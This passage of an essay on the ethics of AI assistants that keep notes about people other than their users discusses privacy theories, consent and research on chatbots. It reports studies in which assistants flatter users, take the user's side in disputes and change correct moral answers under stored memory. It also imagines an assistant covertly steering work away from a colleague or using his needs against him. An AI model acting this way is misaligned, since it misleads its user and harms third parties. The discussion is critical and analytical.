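| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply presented as a person's or an AI's | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

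In the live chat, which is closest to Ana's situation, the chatbot's approval made participants more convinced they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. The second effect is modest, but both came from a single conversation. Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it, so Ana may prefer an assistant that is unfair to Ben.

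In an exploratory analysis of the experiments, approving replies were significantly less likely to mention the other party or consider that party's perspective. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

These experiments did not test whether Ana would be fairer to Ben if her assistant held several explanations of his conduct. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the second version's harsh criticism. The published paper adds that readers often took neutral replies as approval. If the assistant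 lists a new baby, a long commute and boredom as possible reasons for Ben's lateness, Ana may therefore come away as sure of herself as before.

A deeper objection is that explanations someone else thinks up for Ben are not his own. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people understand that person. It didn't make them more accurate, but getting the person's own account did. Epley told University of Chicago Magazine that negotiators who imagined their opponents' point of view also became no better at predicting what the opponents wanted. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, notes that stepping back from one's own feelings can calm them but "cannot supply the partner's missing account".

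These findings are about humans, but language models seem to have a similar weakness. *Mind or Message?* ran 2,880 tests on its finished negotiations, each changing one factor while keeping the evidence the same. When the models' own stake in the outcome changed, so did their guesses about what their partner wanted. An assistant acting for Ana might likewise explain Ben's behaviour in ways that suit her.

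Ana's assistant rarely has Ben's account, but researchers can supply both accounts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses disputes about matters such as overhanging trees and inheritances, with one paragraph from each party, both written from the same facts. It measures whether a language model favours the party presented as the user.

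The best reply is that even wrong explanations can help if they keep Ana from treating her first guess as settled and give her a reason to ask Ben what is going on. That is plausible but untested, and the assistant could offer such explanations when Ana consults it, without remembering anything about Ben.

A file could even make the assistant less fair. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user defends a principle that would excuse a wrong action, then put a related moral question to language models in a new session. GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the one the user's principle favoured in 5.7% of cases when it had the full earlier conversation, and in 18.1% to 41.2% when it had only notes from a commercial memory system, depending on the system. Much of this effect seems to arise when the system writes its notes, because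 it keeps the user's claims as short snippets and drops whatever the assistant said against them. If Ana called Ben lazy and the assistant suggested that he has a new baby, six months later the file would contain only the claim that Ben is lazy.

These conversations were synthetic, but results from real ones are similar. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students and had language models answer personal advice questions with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem may be fixable.

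Bensal and colleagues found that sycophancy fell when the memory system also stored the assistant's side of the conversation, and fell sharply when users had taken back their mistaken claim. In a further test where the stored belief was correct, it led models that had first answered the moral questions wrongly to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. If Ana learns that Ben has a newborn and tells the assistant, a note of this could therefore protect him in later conversations. This argument supports a file only to the extent that it includes Ben's side, and Ana decides whether it does.

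### Avoiding harm to other people

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to tell the whole team that Ben has been late because he is unwell. An assistant that followed only her wishes would send the message. In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling treat *alignment*, roughly whether an AI system acts on the right values, as a relation among the AI agent, the user, the developer and society at large. An assistant could then do everything Ana asks and still be misaligned, because others also have claims on it. The argument goes that it can't weigh those claims unless its reasoning represents what is good or bad for the people affected.

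Ben isn't one of the four parties in this scheme. He counts only as a member of society, whose interests can differ from his. His firm, for example, might benefit from knowing why he is late. Other work gives him even less of a place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that many accounts of alignment take the user and the AI as their basic unit, and it adds only the developer.

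General rules can also provide much of the protection Ben needs without any model of him in particular. For example, the rule "Don't circulate claims about a colleague's health" protects him even if the assistant knows only that he is a colleague.

General rules are not enough when the harm depends on the details of someone's life. Ana asks to move a meeting to half past four, but Ben has told her that he collects his daughter then. If the assistant has kept that fact, it can warn her, which no general rule about meetings would do. This argument supports some memory, though as with the allergy, the useful entry is a short, stated fact. For the email to the team, the assistant only needs to think about how Ben would take it, which it can do within the conversation.

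A danger often left out of the argument is that an assistant can represent someone's interests in detail without giving them any weight. If Ana is selling her car and Ben needs one by Friday, her assistant could use that knowledge to treat him considerately or to hold out for a higher price. Meta advertises Muse partly for getting its users better deals. Language models have been found to make poor use of what they know about a counterpart, which offers some protection for now, but researchers are already training them to do better. Knowing more about Ben makes the assistant safer for him only if its designers have also given it a reason not to use that knowledge against him.

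### The comparison with human acquaintances

Ana already has a model of Ben. She remembers how he takes criticism and guesses what he thinks of their manager, and she never asked his permission. Epley writes in *Be Mindwise* that without the ability to read other minds "cooperative society is barely imaginable". The argument is that if Ana may model Ben without his consent, the software that helps her may do so too.

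An assistant that reasons about Ben within one conversation with Ana is doing much the same thing as a friend who talks over Ben's lateness with her at lunch, and nobody thinks the friend needs Ben's consent. The comparison holds only if the provider doesn't keep the conversation, since a saved chat is itself a record of Ben.

A file differs from a human acquaintance in at least five ways, not all equally important. One is permanence. Ana forgets most of what she notices and revises the rest whenever she sees Ben, while a note stays the same until something changes it. Designers can imitate forgetting, however. Shaikh and colleagues rate how quickly each stored statement goes out of date, so being a doctoral student lasts longer than fixing a particular bug. "Looks tired" should go stale within days, although a stale entry is not necessarily deleted.

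A copied file also looks as authoritative as the original, whereas gossip changes in the retelling and listeners discount it. A similar problem arises when a court compels evidence. Ana would testify from memory and could explain that she was only guessing, but if the court obtains the file, it gets the words "may be depressed" with nobody to explain what they were based on.

Like an assistant's file on a person, a diary can last for decades, be copied by anyone who finds it, and be requested by a court. Yet few people would say that Ana needs Ben's permission to write about him in her diary. Permanence, copying and legal compulsion are reasons to be careful about what a file contains, but on their own they don't show that keeping a file is worse than keeping a diary, which most people accept.

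Concerns about scale and ownership are harder to answer. Ana's diary is one notebook, but if a million people used Muse and each had pages on 50 others, Meta's computers would hold 50 million pages, and Ben could appear in several colleagues' files. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* calls Meta's promises about users' data real but "revocable", and notes that the company earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want. A friend can also break a confidence, but Meta could change the terms for millions of users in one update.

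Defenders can answer that better engineering would remove this difference. Shaikh and colleagues design their system to keep the stored statements on the user's device and under the user's control, and Meta plans a version of Muse that only the user can unlock. If such designs work and companies keep to them, the file comes much closer to a diary. It would still differ in that the assistant writes its own notes. Most people put very little about their colleagues in a diary because writing takes effort, and the assistant removes that limit.

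## Can a model wrong the person it describes if nobody else sees it?

Suppose no person ever reads the line about Ben. Ana never opens her assistant's memory settings, the provider's staff don't look, and no hacker or court obtains the file. Most objections to keeping files on other people concern what happens when somebody reads the files, so they don't apply here. Whether Ben still has a complaint depends on what privacy is and whether software can know or believe something about him. It also depends on what the assistant does with the line, since it can use the line even if no person sees it.

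### Access and control

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether privacy is a matter of access or of control. On an *access account*, Ben loses privacy when someone actually learns something personal about him. On a *control account*, he loses it once he can no longer decide who learns it. The disagreement became practically important in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting internet and phone records in bulk. The control account implies that the agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations, while the access account implies that they invaded the privacy only of people whose records an analyst opened.

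Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with a story about a diary. The owner leaves it in a coffee shop, returns half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. The owner has certainly lost control of it. But if the stranger kept it shut and was only looking after it, Macnish thinks the owner's privacy is intact. Macnish then varies whether the stranger reads the diary and whether she tries blackmail:

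| What the stranger does | Loss of privacy | Loss of security |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the diary shut and returns it | No | No |
| Reads it and returns it without a word | Yes | No |
| Reads it and demands money | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps it shut, pretends to have read it and demands money | No | Yes |

In the last case the owner is harmed although nobody has read a word. Macnish considers this worse than a silent reading, and concludes that seizing control of someone's information can harm them more than invading their privacy. An access theorist can therefore object strongly to bulk collection, or to a page about Ben, while denying that anyone has lost any privacy.

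So on this account, the sealed note leaves Ben's privacy untouched. The account has an odder consequence if he is tired because of a new baby. "May be depressed" then gives a reader no fact about his health, so an access theorist might have to say that Ben keeps his medical privacy even if Ana reads the guess aloud at a meeting. He would rightly be angry, but about a falsehood rather than a loss of privacy.

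Control theorists reach the opposite verdict on the sealed note. They think Ben has already lost some privacy because he can't decide who reads it. But he never decided what Ana remembers or guesses about him either, so unless control theorists restrict their claim, every acquaintance takes away a little of his privacy. Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the most thorough defender of control, restricts it to intimate matters, which surely include depression. She also offers a good example, in which a peeping Tom looks through a bedroom window but the woman inside hides under the bed in time. Inness thinks he has invaded her privacy, not merely threatened it. Macnish replies that he invaded a private space but only threatened her information. Ben's case involves only information, so Macnish's concession about space doesn't apply to it.

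More recent work has narrowed the gap. Asgarinia (2023), in *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, describes Leonhard Menges's version of the control account. Menges distinguishes leeway control, the ability to stop information from flowing, from *source control*, which people have when information about them flows because they want it to. In his version of the diary story, the stranger is very strong and has resolved to read the last entry before three o'clock. Just before then, the owner comes back and invites her to read it. The owner could not have stopped her, but Menges thinks the owner loses no privacy, because the owner wanted her to read the entry.

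Source control is at stake only when information flows to another agent, and on Menges's view none flows until somebody accesses it. Asgarinia argues that the two accounts, suitably revised, agree in every case. Menges and Macnish should at least both say that Ben has lost nothing yet in the case of the sealed note, unless the assistant itself counts as somebody who has accessed the information.

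### Whether an AI's own processing counts as access

Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, compare an AI system to a neighbour's cat. A cat may watch someone's daily routine, but few people would feel that it had intruded the way its owner would by watching, because, they argue, the owner attaches meaning to what she sees. They think privacy matters because people care how others perceive them. People show different sides of themselves to different people, watch the reactions and adjust. Someone who makes jokes and gets no laughs may learn that he isn't witty. They conclude that an AI system poses no threat to what they call "privacy per se", because it gathers data and builds profiles but doesn't perceive anyone as another person would.

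That was a natural position in early 2022, when the main examples were tracking systems and credit scores, but it fits a modern assistant less well. Unlike the neighbour's cat, an assistant can write "looks tired, may be depressed". Philosophers can dispute whether writing that takes real understanding, but the assistant does connect lateness, tiredness and mood much as a person would. And if defenders of third-party models argue that an assistant will be fair to Ben because it grasps his point of view, they can't easily also argue that its files are harmless because it understands nothing.

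Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, argues that a machine can reduce someone's privacy without consciousness or human-level thought. Kerr starts from the theory that a person's privacy depends on what others know about them. On this view, a machine can know something in the relevant sense if it forms the belief by a reliable process, as robots that find their way around already do. Many machines can then act on such beliefs and affect people's opportunities with no human involved. By this standard, the assistant may know that Ben arrives late and looks tired, and it reduces his privacy to that extent. But lateness and a tired face are poor evidence of depression, so the medical guess, which he would mind most, hardly comes from a reliable process and would not reduce his privacy on this account.

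In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of access rather than give a single verdict. *Weak access* requires only that a system acquire personal information, while *strong access* requires that some subject perceive or understand it. Strong access is the kind that affects a person's interest in how others interpret them. Register and colleagues find it plausible that understanding is enough for strong access, in which case AI agents may be capable of it fairly soon. Others might insist that it requires consciousness, which Register and colleagues think is less likely to arrive soon but don't rule out.

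Weak access can still harm people, as when an algorithm rejects a job application and no person looks at it. It can also help them, since a patient could confide in an AI therapist without anybody knowing in the strong sense. But this benefit goes to people who choose to confide, and Ben has not confided in anyone.

### Inference from what people let others see

Even if the assistant counts as an observer, it has observed nothing that Ben hid, since he walked into the office late in front of everyone. The assistant based its medical guess on what he let people see, and philosophers disagree about whether such an inference can violate a right.

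*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) begins with a real case that resembles Ben's. In 2014 the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people it scanned or asking their permission. The charity said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Petitioners accused it of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and within nine days the charity took the app down permanently.

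The charity's reasoning follows that of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people give up their right to privacy over whatever they make public, even by accident. Rumbold and Wilson answer that nobody can waive a right by accident. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car still owns the car. They apply the same point to inference using the example of Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote research, unaware that an expert could detect her rare genetic disorder from it. They argue that a researcher who detects the disorder and tells the newspapers violates Annabel's right to privacy, because she meant to publish her DNA but not the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, Ben did not give up his right to privacy over his state of mind by coming to work, because he did not mean to disclose it.

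Rumbold and Wilson's argument doesn't depend on the newspapers. In a second version, Annabel chats at a party with Sherlock Holmes, who deduces the disorder from her stories. If Holmes knows that she is trying to keep it private, they accept that he infringes her right merely by trying to work it out. A sealed note could therefore wrong Ben, and apparently a colleague could too, by noticing his new clothes and good mood and concluding that he has met someone. Rumbold and Wilson soften this by pointing out that people often can't help drawing a conclusion, and that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

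Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, finds this consequence unacceptable and defends the opposite view, the *Inference Principle*: anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. In one example, Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim with details of his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of this kind of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does. Mainz can't see how these steps, each innocent, could add up to a violation. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Mainz argues, Tim might have a duty to look away when Jones drives home, cover his ears when Jones mentions the truck, and even avoid logic courses.

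Mainz also mentions an opposing argument by Lauritz Munch, whose *symmetry thesis* is that, as far as privacy goes, there is no good reason to distinguish seeing a fact with an X-ray device from inferring it from statistics. On this view, if it would be wrong to scan Ben for depression, it would be equally wrong to infer his depression from statistics. Mainz suggests that the Inference Principle explains why people react differently to the two cases, since the inference might use only legitimately obtained information.

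The objection that Rumbold and Wilson would forbid ordinary thinking is persuasive about people but much weaker about software. Tim can't unlearn what he knows about trucks, but a provider can instruct an assistant not to draw conclusions about the health of people who aren't its users, without restricting anyone's freedom of thought. Mainz would reply that Tim's model is software too. But even the Inference Principle doesn't clearly protect the note about Ben. It requires that the assistant obtained its information legitimately, which is questionable if it read Ben's emails to Ana while doing another task. Mainz also assumes that the inference is correct, and this one may not be. Finally, the principle covers only drawing a conclusion, so keeping a written record of it needs a separate justification.

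### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Ben might object to the mere fact that someone thinks this of him, which is a simpler complaint than a breach of privacy. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, whatever the believer goes on to do. They call this *doxastic wronging*. In their example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception, proud of having refused every drink. His wife smells alcohol that a colleague spilled on his sleeve and concludes that he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder think her belief wrongs him even if she never acts on it.

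Critics usually say the wrong lies in how hastily the wife reached her conclusion, or in the cold look that followed, rather than in the belief itself. Mainz takes the common view that thoughts alone, even racist ones, violate nobody's rights, though acting on them may. People also can't choose their beliefs at will, so it seems harsh to blame them for what they believe. The hardest problem is that the wife did smell alcohol, and reasonable people are supposed to believe what their evidence supports. Basu and Schroeder answer that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, so she was not yet entitled to hers. On this view, the guess about Ben may wrong him because it matters so much and rests on so little evidence. A well-supported belief about his health presumably would not wrong him.

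This idea is difficult to apply to an assistant. Kerr may be right that machines form beliefs in the sense that knowledge requires, but the wife's belief also hurts because her husband has a claim on her trust and she has let him down. Ben has no such relationship with Ana's assistant. The word "may" also makes the note a suspicion rather than a settled belief. The objection that nobody chooses their beliefs is much weaker here, because engineers can decide in advance what kinds of conclusion an assistant should draw and keep. But that makes the engineers responsible for what they did rather than for what they believed. Doxastic wronging fits Ben's case best if Ana adopts the guess and starts to see him as depressed, but by then the note is no longer sealed.

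A far more detailed model might itself be wronged, rather than the person it copies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a very advanced AI might study human psychology by running simulations of people so detailed that they were conscious, and might destroy them once it had learned enough. He called this *mind crime*. We have no good reason to think that a page of notes about Ben, or a language model answering survey questions in his place, comes close to this, and philosophers dispute whether any simulation could be conscious. Even a model that predicted Ben very well might feel nothing. But if a simulation of Ben did have moral status, deleting it, which would be the obvious remedy for him, could seriously harm it.

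### How an unread note can still affect Ben

An assistant keeps notes so that it can use them, which can include telling someone else what they contain. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, in *AI Gossip*, argue that chatbots can gossip about people even though they have no concern for whether their output is true. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist. After he published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, other chatbots described him in hostile terms. Krueger and Osler worry especially about gossip between chatbots, because the social norms that restrain human gossip are absent and a story can grow unchecked.

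Gossip needs a listener, so a line that stays in Ana's memory file isn't gossip. But her assistant might one day arrange a meeting with the assistant of Ben's manager and mention that Ben may need a light schedule. The guess would then spread without any person reading it. The manager's assistant also wouldn't have Ana's original remark, so it would have no way to tell how weak the evidence was. Register and colleagues describe a similar risk, that one person's assistant will disclose something sensitive to another's. They add that assistants could also protect people, for instance by agreeing on a time and place to meet without passing on the private reasons.

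The assistant can also use the note without repeating it. Suppose Ana asks who should lead a demanding project. The assistant retrieves the line about Ben, recommends another colleague, Carla, and explains that Carla is well organised. This is true, so Ana has no reason to ask more. Ben misses the opportunity, and neither he nor Ana learns that an old remark about moving a meeting influenced the recommendation. Bensal and colleagues found that stored notes can change a language model's answers to moral questions, which makes such a case plausible, although their notes recorded users' principles rather than guesses about colleagues.

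Elliott and Soifer recognise harms of this kind. A bank's algorithm can lead it to refuse someone a loan although no person has formed an opinion of them. They class this as damage to *security interests*, meaning people's interest in not being harmed by the use of information about them, and they keep it separate from privacy. In Ben's case the two are harder to separate. If the assistant regularly steers demanding work away from him, Ana may come to think of him as someone who doesn't do demanding work. Her perception of him has then changed, and Elliott and Soifer think privacy protects how others perceive us. Ben can't adjust how he presents himself in response, because he doesn't know what went wrong.

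This objection depends on the assistant using the note, but not on any theory of privacy or view about machine minds. Designers could prevent that use by keeping guesses about third parties out of later advice, but then they would have little reason to store them.

Ben may have a complaint even if the assistant never uses the note. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and would answer to nobody. They call this *domination*, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they ever use it. If information about someone gives its holder that kind of power, holding it can wrong that person even while nobody reads it.

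Macnish describes a similar position in terms of risk. Drawing on work by Hélène Hermansson, Sven Ove Hansson and Jonathan Wolff, Macnish asks who bears the risk of a decision, who benefits from it and who makes it. While people control their own information, they fill all three roles themselves. Once a stranger has the diary, she decides and stands to benefit, but the owner bears the risk. With the note, Ana and the provider decide and benefit, and Ben bears the risk. However, much of the harm in Macnish's account comes from fear. People who suspect that someone may read their secrets grow careful about what they say, and some stop going to demonstrations. Ben suspects nothing, so he avoids that harm, but he is still exposed, and republicans treat that as a wrong in itself.

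An obvious difficulty for the republican view is that people are exposed to one another's power all the time. Ana could damage Ben's reputation with a single remark, with or without an assistant, and the stranger who guards the diary seems to deserve thanks. Republicans can reply that it matters whether anything keeps the power in check. Ben can confront Ana, complain to their manager or tell colleagues his side, and she knows it. He has no comparable way to check the provider. If this reply works, a note that nobody can read is very different from one that nobody happens to read. A file that only Ana can unlock would remove most of the provider's power over Ben, but it would leave Ana's power in place and make it harder for anyone else to find out what information she holds.

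### How people react to inferences about themselves

The best recent evidence on what people mind comes from Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They adapted the design of Shaikh and colleagues' general user models into a tool that draws unstated conclusions from a person's ChatGPT history, and tried it with 18 regular users. Nearly all the participants rated 12 conclusions about themselves, giving 215 ratings in total. Participants chose half of their conclusions, and the tool chose the rest because it scored them as especially sensitive.

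Participants were mostly curious, not upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
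| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman didn't dispute the suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she was disturbed that the system could have worked it out from what she had written. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, participants thought 23 were of little use for the system to know. Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate, which fits Carissa Véliz's view that wrong and right guesses are both worrying.

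Participants also cared who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them, and 2.34 when outside apps used them to take actions on the person's behalf.

These results offer little reassurance about Ben. The study was small, its participants described themselves as very familiar with AI, and they were judging inferences about themselves that they could trace to their own messages. Many accepted the platform's use of the inferences because they had chosen to deal with it. One had decided that help with writing emails was worth the loss of privacy. Ben made no such choice and gets no such benefit. He also does not know that anything is drawing conclusions about him, so he would probably find the guess about his mood both intrusive and surprising, the combination that participants liked least.

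## Can consent be given by, or for, the people described?

If Ben had agreed to the note in advance, it wouldn't surprise him, and most of the objections to it would no longer apply. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when a patient lets a dentist drill a tooth. Medical ethics and data protection law word the conditions for valid consent differently, but both broadly require that people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse without penalty, agree to a specific use, and can change their minds later.

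Ben doesn't know that the note exists, so he hasn't agreed to it. Telling him would only partly solve this. Before the assistant draws an inference, nobody knows what it will be, so the provider could only warn him that software may form some view of him. Afterwards, to be honest with him, the provider would have to ask whether the assistant may keep its guess that he is depressed, when he might have wanted to prevent it from making that guess at all.

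He would also have to be free to refuse. If Ana asks him over lunch, he can say no with only a moment's awkwardness, but if his manager asks, he may worry that refusing will make him look as if he's hiding something. The only sure way to keep his emails out of Ana's assistant is to stop writing to her, which he can't do while they work together.

Consent to one use doesn't extend to every other use. Ben may be glad for Ana's assistant to remember his nut allergy when she plans a dinner, but object if it brings up his health when she is choosing someone for a work trip. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about private messages. They built an AI imitation of one co-author from ten years of his messages, and acknowledge that sending a message in a private channel isn't consent to its use in a setting with different rules on retention, training and legal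 access. Ana's assistant keeps its note about Ben for any later task, so there is no specific use for him to agree to.

Ben also cannot withdraw on his own. To get the note deleted, he would have to learn that it exists, persuade Ana to delete it, and rely on her to find every copy.

A provider could fix some of these failures by writing to Ben, explaining what it does and giving him a delete button. But even with a good form, it couldn't tell him in advance what it will infer. Still, missing consent doesn't by itself show that a record wrongs him, just as nobody needs a colleague's permission to notice that he is late. The case for asking Ben first is strong when the record is a guess that he is depressed, and weak when it is his job title.

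### Why Ana can't agree on Ben's behalf

Parents can consent for their children, and adults can appoint someone to make medical decisions for them if they fall ill. These proxies get their authority from the law or from the person they represent, and they have a duty to decide in that person's interest. Ana has no such authority, because Ben is a competent adult who has appointed nobody. She also benefits from the assistant's knowledge of him, which makes her a poor judge of whether that knowledge serves his interests.

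One person's consent can seem sufficient when it isn't, because other people's privacy can depend on what she discloses. This is called *interdependent privacy*. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) traces the dependence to two sources. Some data concern several people at once, such as a group photo or a shared calendar entry. Other data concern one person but reveal something about another, because friends tend to be alike and relatives share genes. The paper's best-known example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data through Facebook from people who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who had not agreed to anything.

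Ana's message about the meeting is of the first kind. It concerns both her schedule and Ben's lateness, and her account settings apply to both. A single click therefore looks like permission for everything in the message, although she was entitled to give permission only for the part about herself.

A workable rule also has to let Ana talk about her own life, including the people in it, without treating her consent as theirs. If everyone mentioned in a message could veto its use, she couldn't ask for advice about her divorce without her husband's permission, or about a bullying manager without the manager's.

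*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which examines a law that the European Commission proposed in 2017, gives the example of Alice emailing Bob about Carol. Alice and Bob have both let their email provider analyse their messages, and the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who has not consented. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, recommended that processing based on users' consent "must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms" of the other people whose data are involved. Under this wording, Carol can't veto the processing, but she keeps her protection even though Alice and Bob have consented. The same rule would let Ana's assistant move the meeting, but Ben could still complain about the guess.

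Much then depends on how careful Ana is. Hussain and colleagues summarise a framework by Bernadette Kamleitner and Vince Mitchell, in which people who share others' data must realise that data are moving, recognise that someone else has a stake in them, and respect that stake. Assistants make even the first step difficult. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT saved nearly all the memories without a detected request, and Jarin and colleagues note that users also disclose information unintentionally when they paste in an email or share a document to get a task done. Ana may share three paragraphs about Ben when she only wanted a politer reply. Reminders might help, since Hussain and colleagues cite other research which found that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences.

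### How much users tell chatbots about other people

Users have shared other people's personal information with ChatGPT since its first months. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) read 200 conversations dating from December 2022 to March 2023, taken from ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing chats. They found personal information in 106, but they had deliberately picked more of the chats in which software had detected a lot of personal data, so the figure doesn't show how common such chats were. Users often disclosed information about others when the task involved other people. One pasted in an exchange about poor living conditions that included the names, email addresses and phone numbers of both the user and the staff member handling the complaint. Another took the trouble to replace every name in a set of patients' messages with a placeholder.

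*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their chats. Software detected personal data in over 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove it. Many of the names came from stories, however, and may have been fictional. The researchers also planned a category for quoted emails and messages, which would have come closest to counting disclosures about third parties. They dropped it because GPT-4's accuracy at spotting such text was below 70% in their checks.

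Newer counts are larger but don't fill this gap. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed 100,342 publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, collected in August 2025, and found a privacy problem in 8.1%. They recorded 1,492 disclosures of names but didn't separate users' names from other people's. The 8.1% figure is probably too low, because people had chosen to share these chats and because, in a check against human reviewers, the software missed 31 of the 100 conversations that had a problem. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports disclosures in 428,865 of 1,242,109 user messages, or about 35%, but it counts what users revealed about themselves. Its categories include family life and relationships, though a remark that exposed only a colleague would presumably not count.

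The gap between 8% and 70% comes largely from different samples and different definitions of personal data, and none of these studies measures how often a chat exposes someone like Ben. Research on assistants in general also rarely covers people in his position. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that involve people besides the main user. They made 123 classifications of the roles those people played. In only eight was the person present purely as information in someone else's messages, files or other data. In most of the others, the person shared the assistant or communicated with its user through it.

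Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of messages from one man's accounts, which involved 2,949 other people, including friends, colleagues and former partners. None had explicitly consented, and some of his close friends had since died. The researchers removed other people's names and had a person watch each session in case the system disclosed something private. An ethics board also reviewed their work, but no such board oversees an ordinary user who connects an inbox to an assistant.

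### Whether a language model notices the other person

An assistant could protect Ben without asking him if it recognised that a message concerned him and judged what he would mind. Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench, released in June 2026, to test those skills. They had a language model rewrite existing privacy scenarios, each with one main person, so that the data also exposed someone else, for instance through a group chat or a contact list. After automated checks, 97 scenarios remained, each a seven-sentence story. The researchers withheld the last sentence because it gave away what sharing would reveal about the other people. They then asked eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families nine questions, each in five wordings. The largest model from each family also marked all the answers, including its own.

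| Question | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data belong to several people? | Always "yes" | Six of eight models above 90% |
| Who are the secondary subjects, the other people exposed? | Depends on the story | Seven of eight below 74% |
| Would sharing be appropriate? | Always "no" | Five of eight below 77% |

The answer key makes two of these results hard to interpret. A program that refused every request to share information would score 100% on the last question, but it would be useless to Ana, who sometimes needs to tell a caterer about Ben's allergy. The two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96% on that question but only about 61% to 73% on naming the secondary subjects. Their high scores may come from recognizing the risk in general terms or just from a tendency to refuse. Adding matched stories in which sharing is fine would show which explanation is right. The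 tested models are also older and smaller than current assistants, and they only answered questions, whereas an assistant with access to Ana's mail would have to act.

Naming the right people matters for consent as well, because an assistant can't ask permission from someone it has failed to notice.

### The identification problem

Even if the assistant notices Ben, the provider has to find him to ask his permission. The note identifies him only as "Ben, colleague", so the provider would need his surname, an address and probably his employer, and would have to confirm that it had the right person. If it contacted the wrong Ben, a stranger would receive a message about somebody else's mood. If Ben himself refused, the provider would have to keep enough information to recognise him the next time Ana mentioned him. Although he wanted no file, he would have one containing his name, his contact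 details and the fact that he objected.

Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a smart home assistant that detects someone's spouse coming home late every night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The assistant has drawn a conclusion about a person it hasn't identified. Dickey argues that notice and consent assume that someone signs up and ticks a box, and that a company can't meaningfully ask such a person for consent.

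Asking Ben for consent is easier if he has written to Ana, because his address is already in her inbox and the provider would need no new information to reach him. But it would be using his address for something he never gave it for. The request would also tell him that Ana discusses him with an assistant, so protecting his privacy would mean giving up some of hers. With millions of users, people with many acquaintances would receive so many requests that they would soon agree or refuse without reading them.

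Wellyanto and colleagues propose that messaging services handle consent, since they can already identify both parties to a conversation. A service could notify Ben when Ana connects an assistant, let him refuse for that conversation, and let him revoke access later. This avoids the extra data collection. But it would cover only his messages, not what Ana types about him elsewhere, and it works only if the assistant goes through the service. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, and critics objected that the other person in each conversation isn't notified and can't opt out. The plugin reads a copy of the message archive on the user's own computer, where the messaging service can't enforce a refusal.

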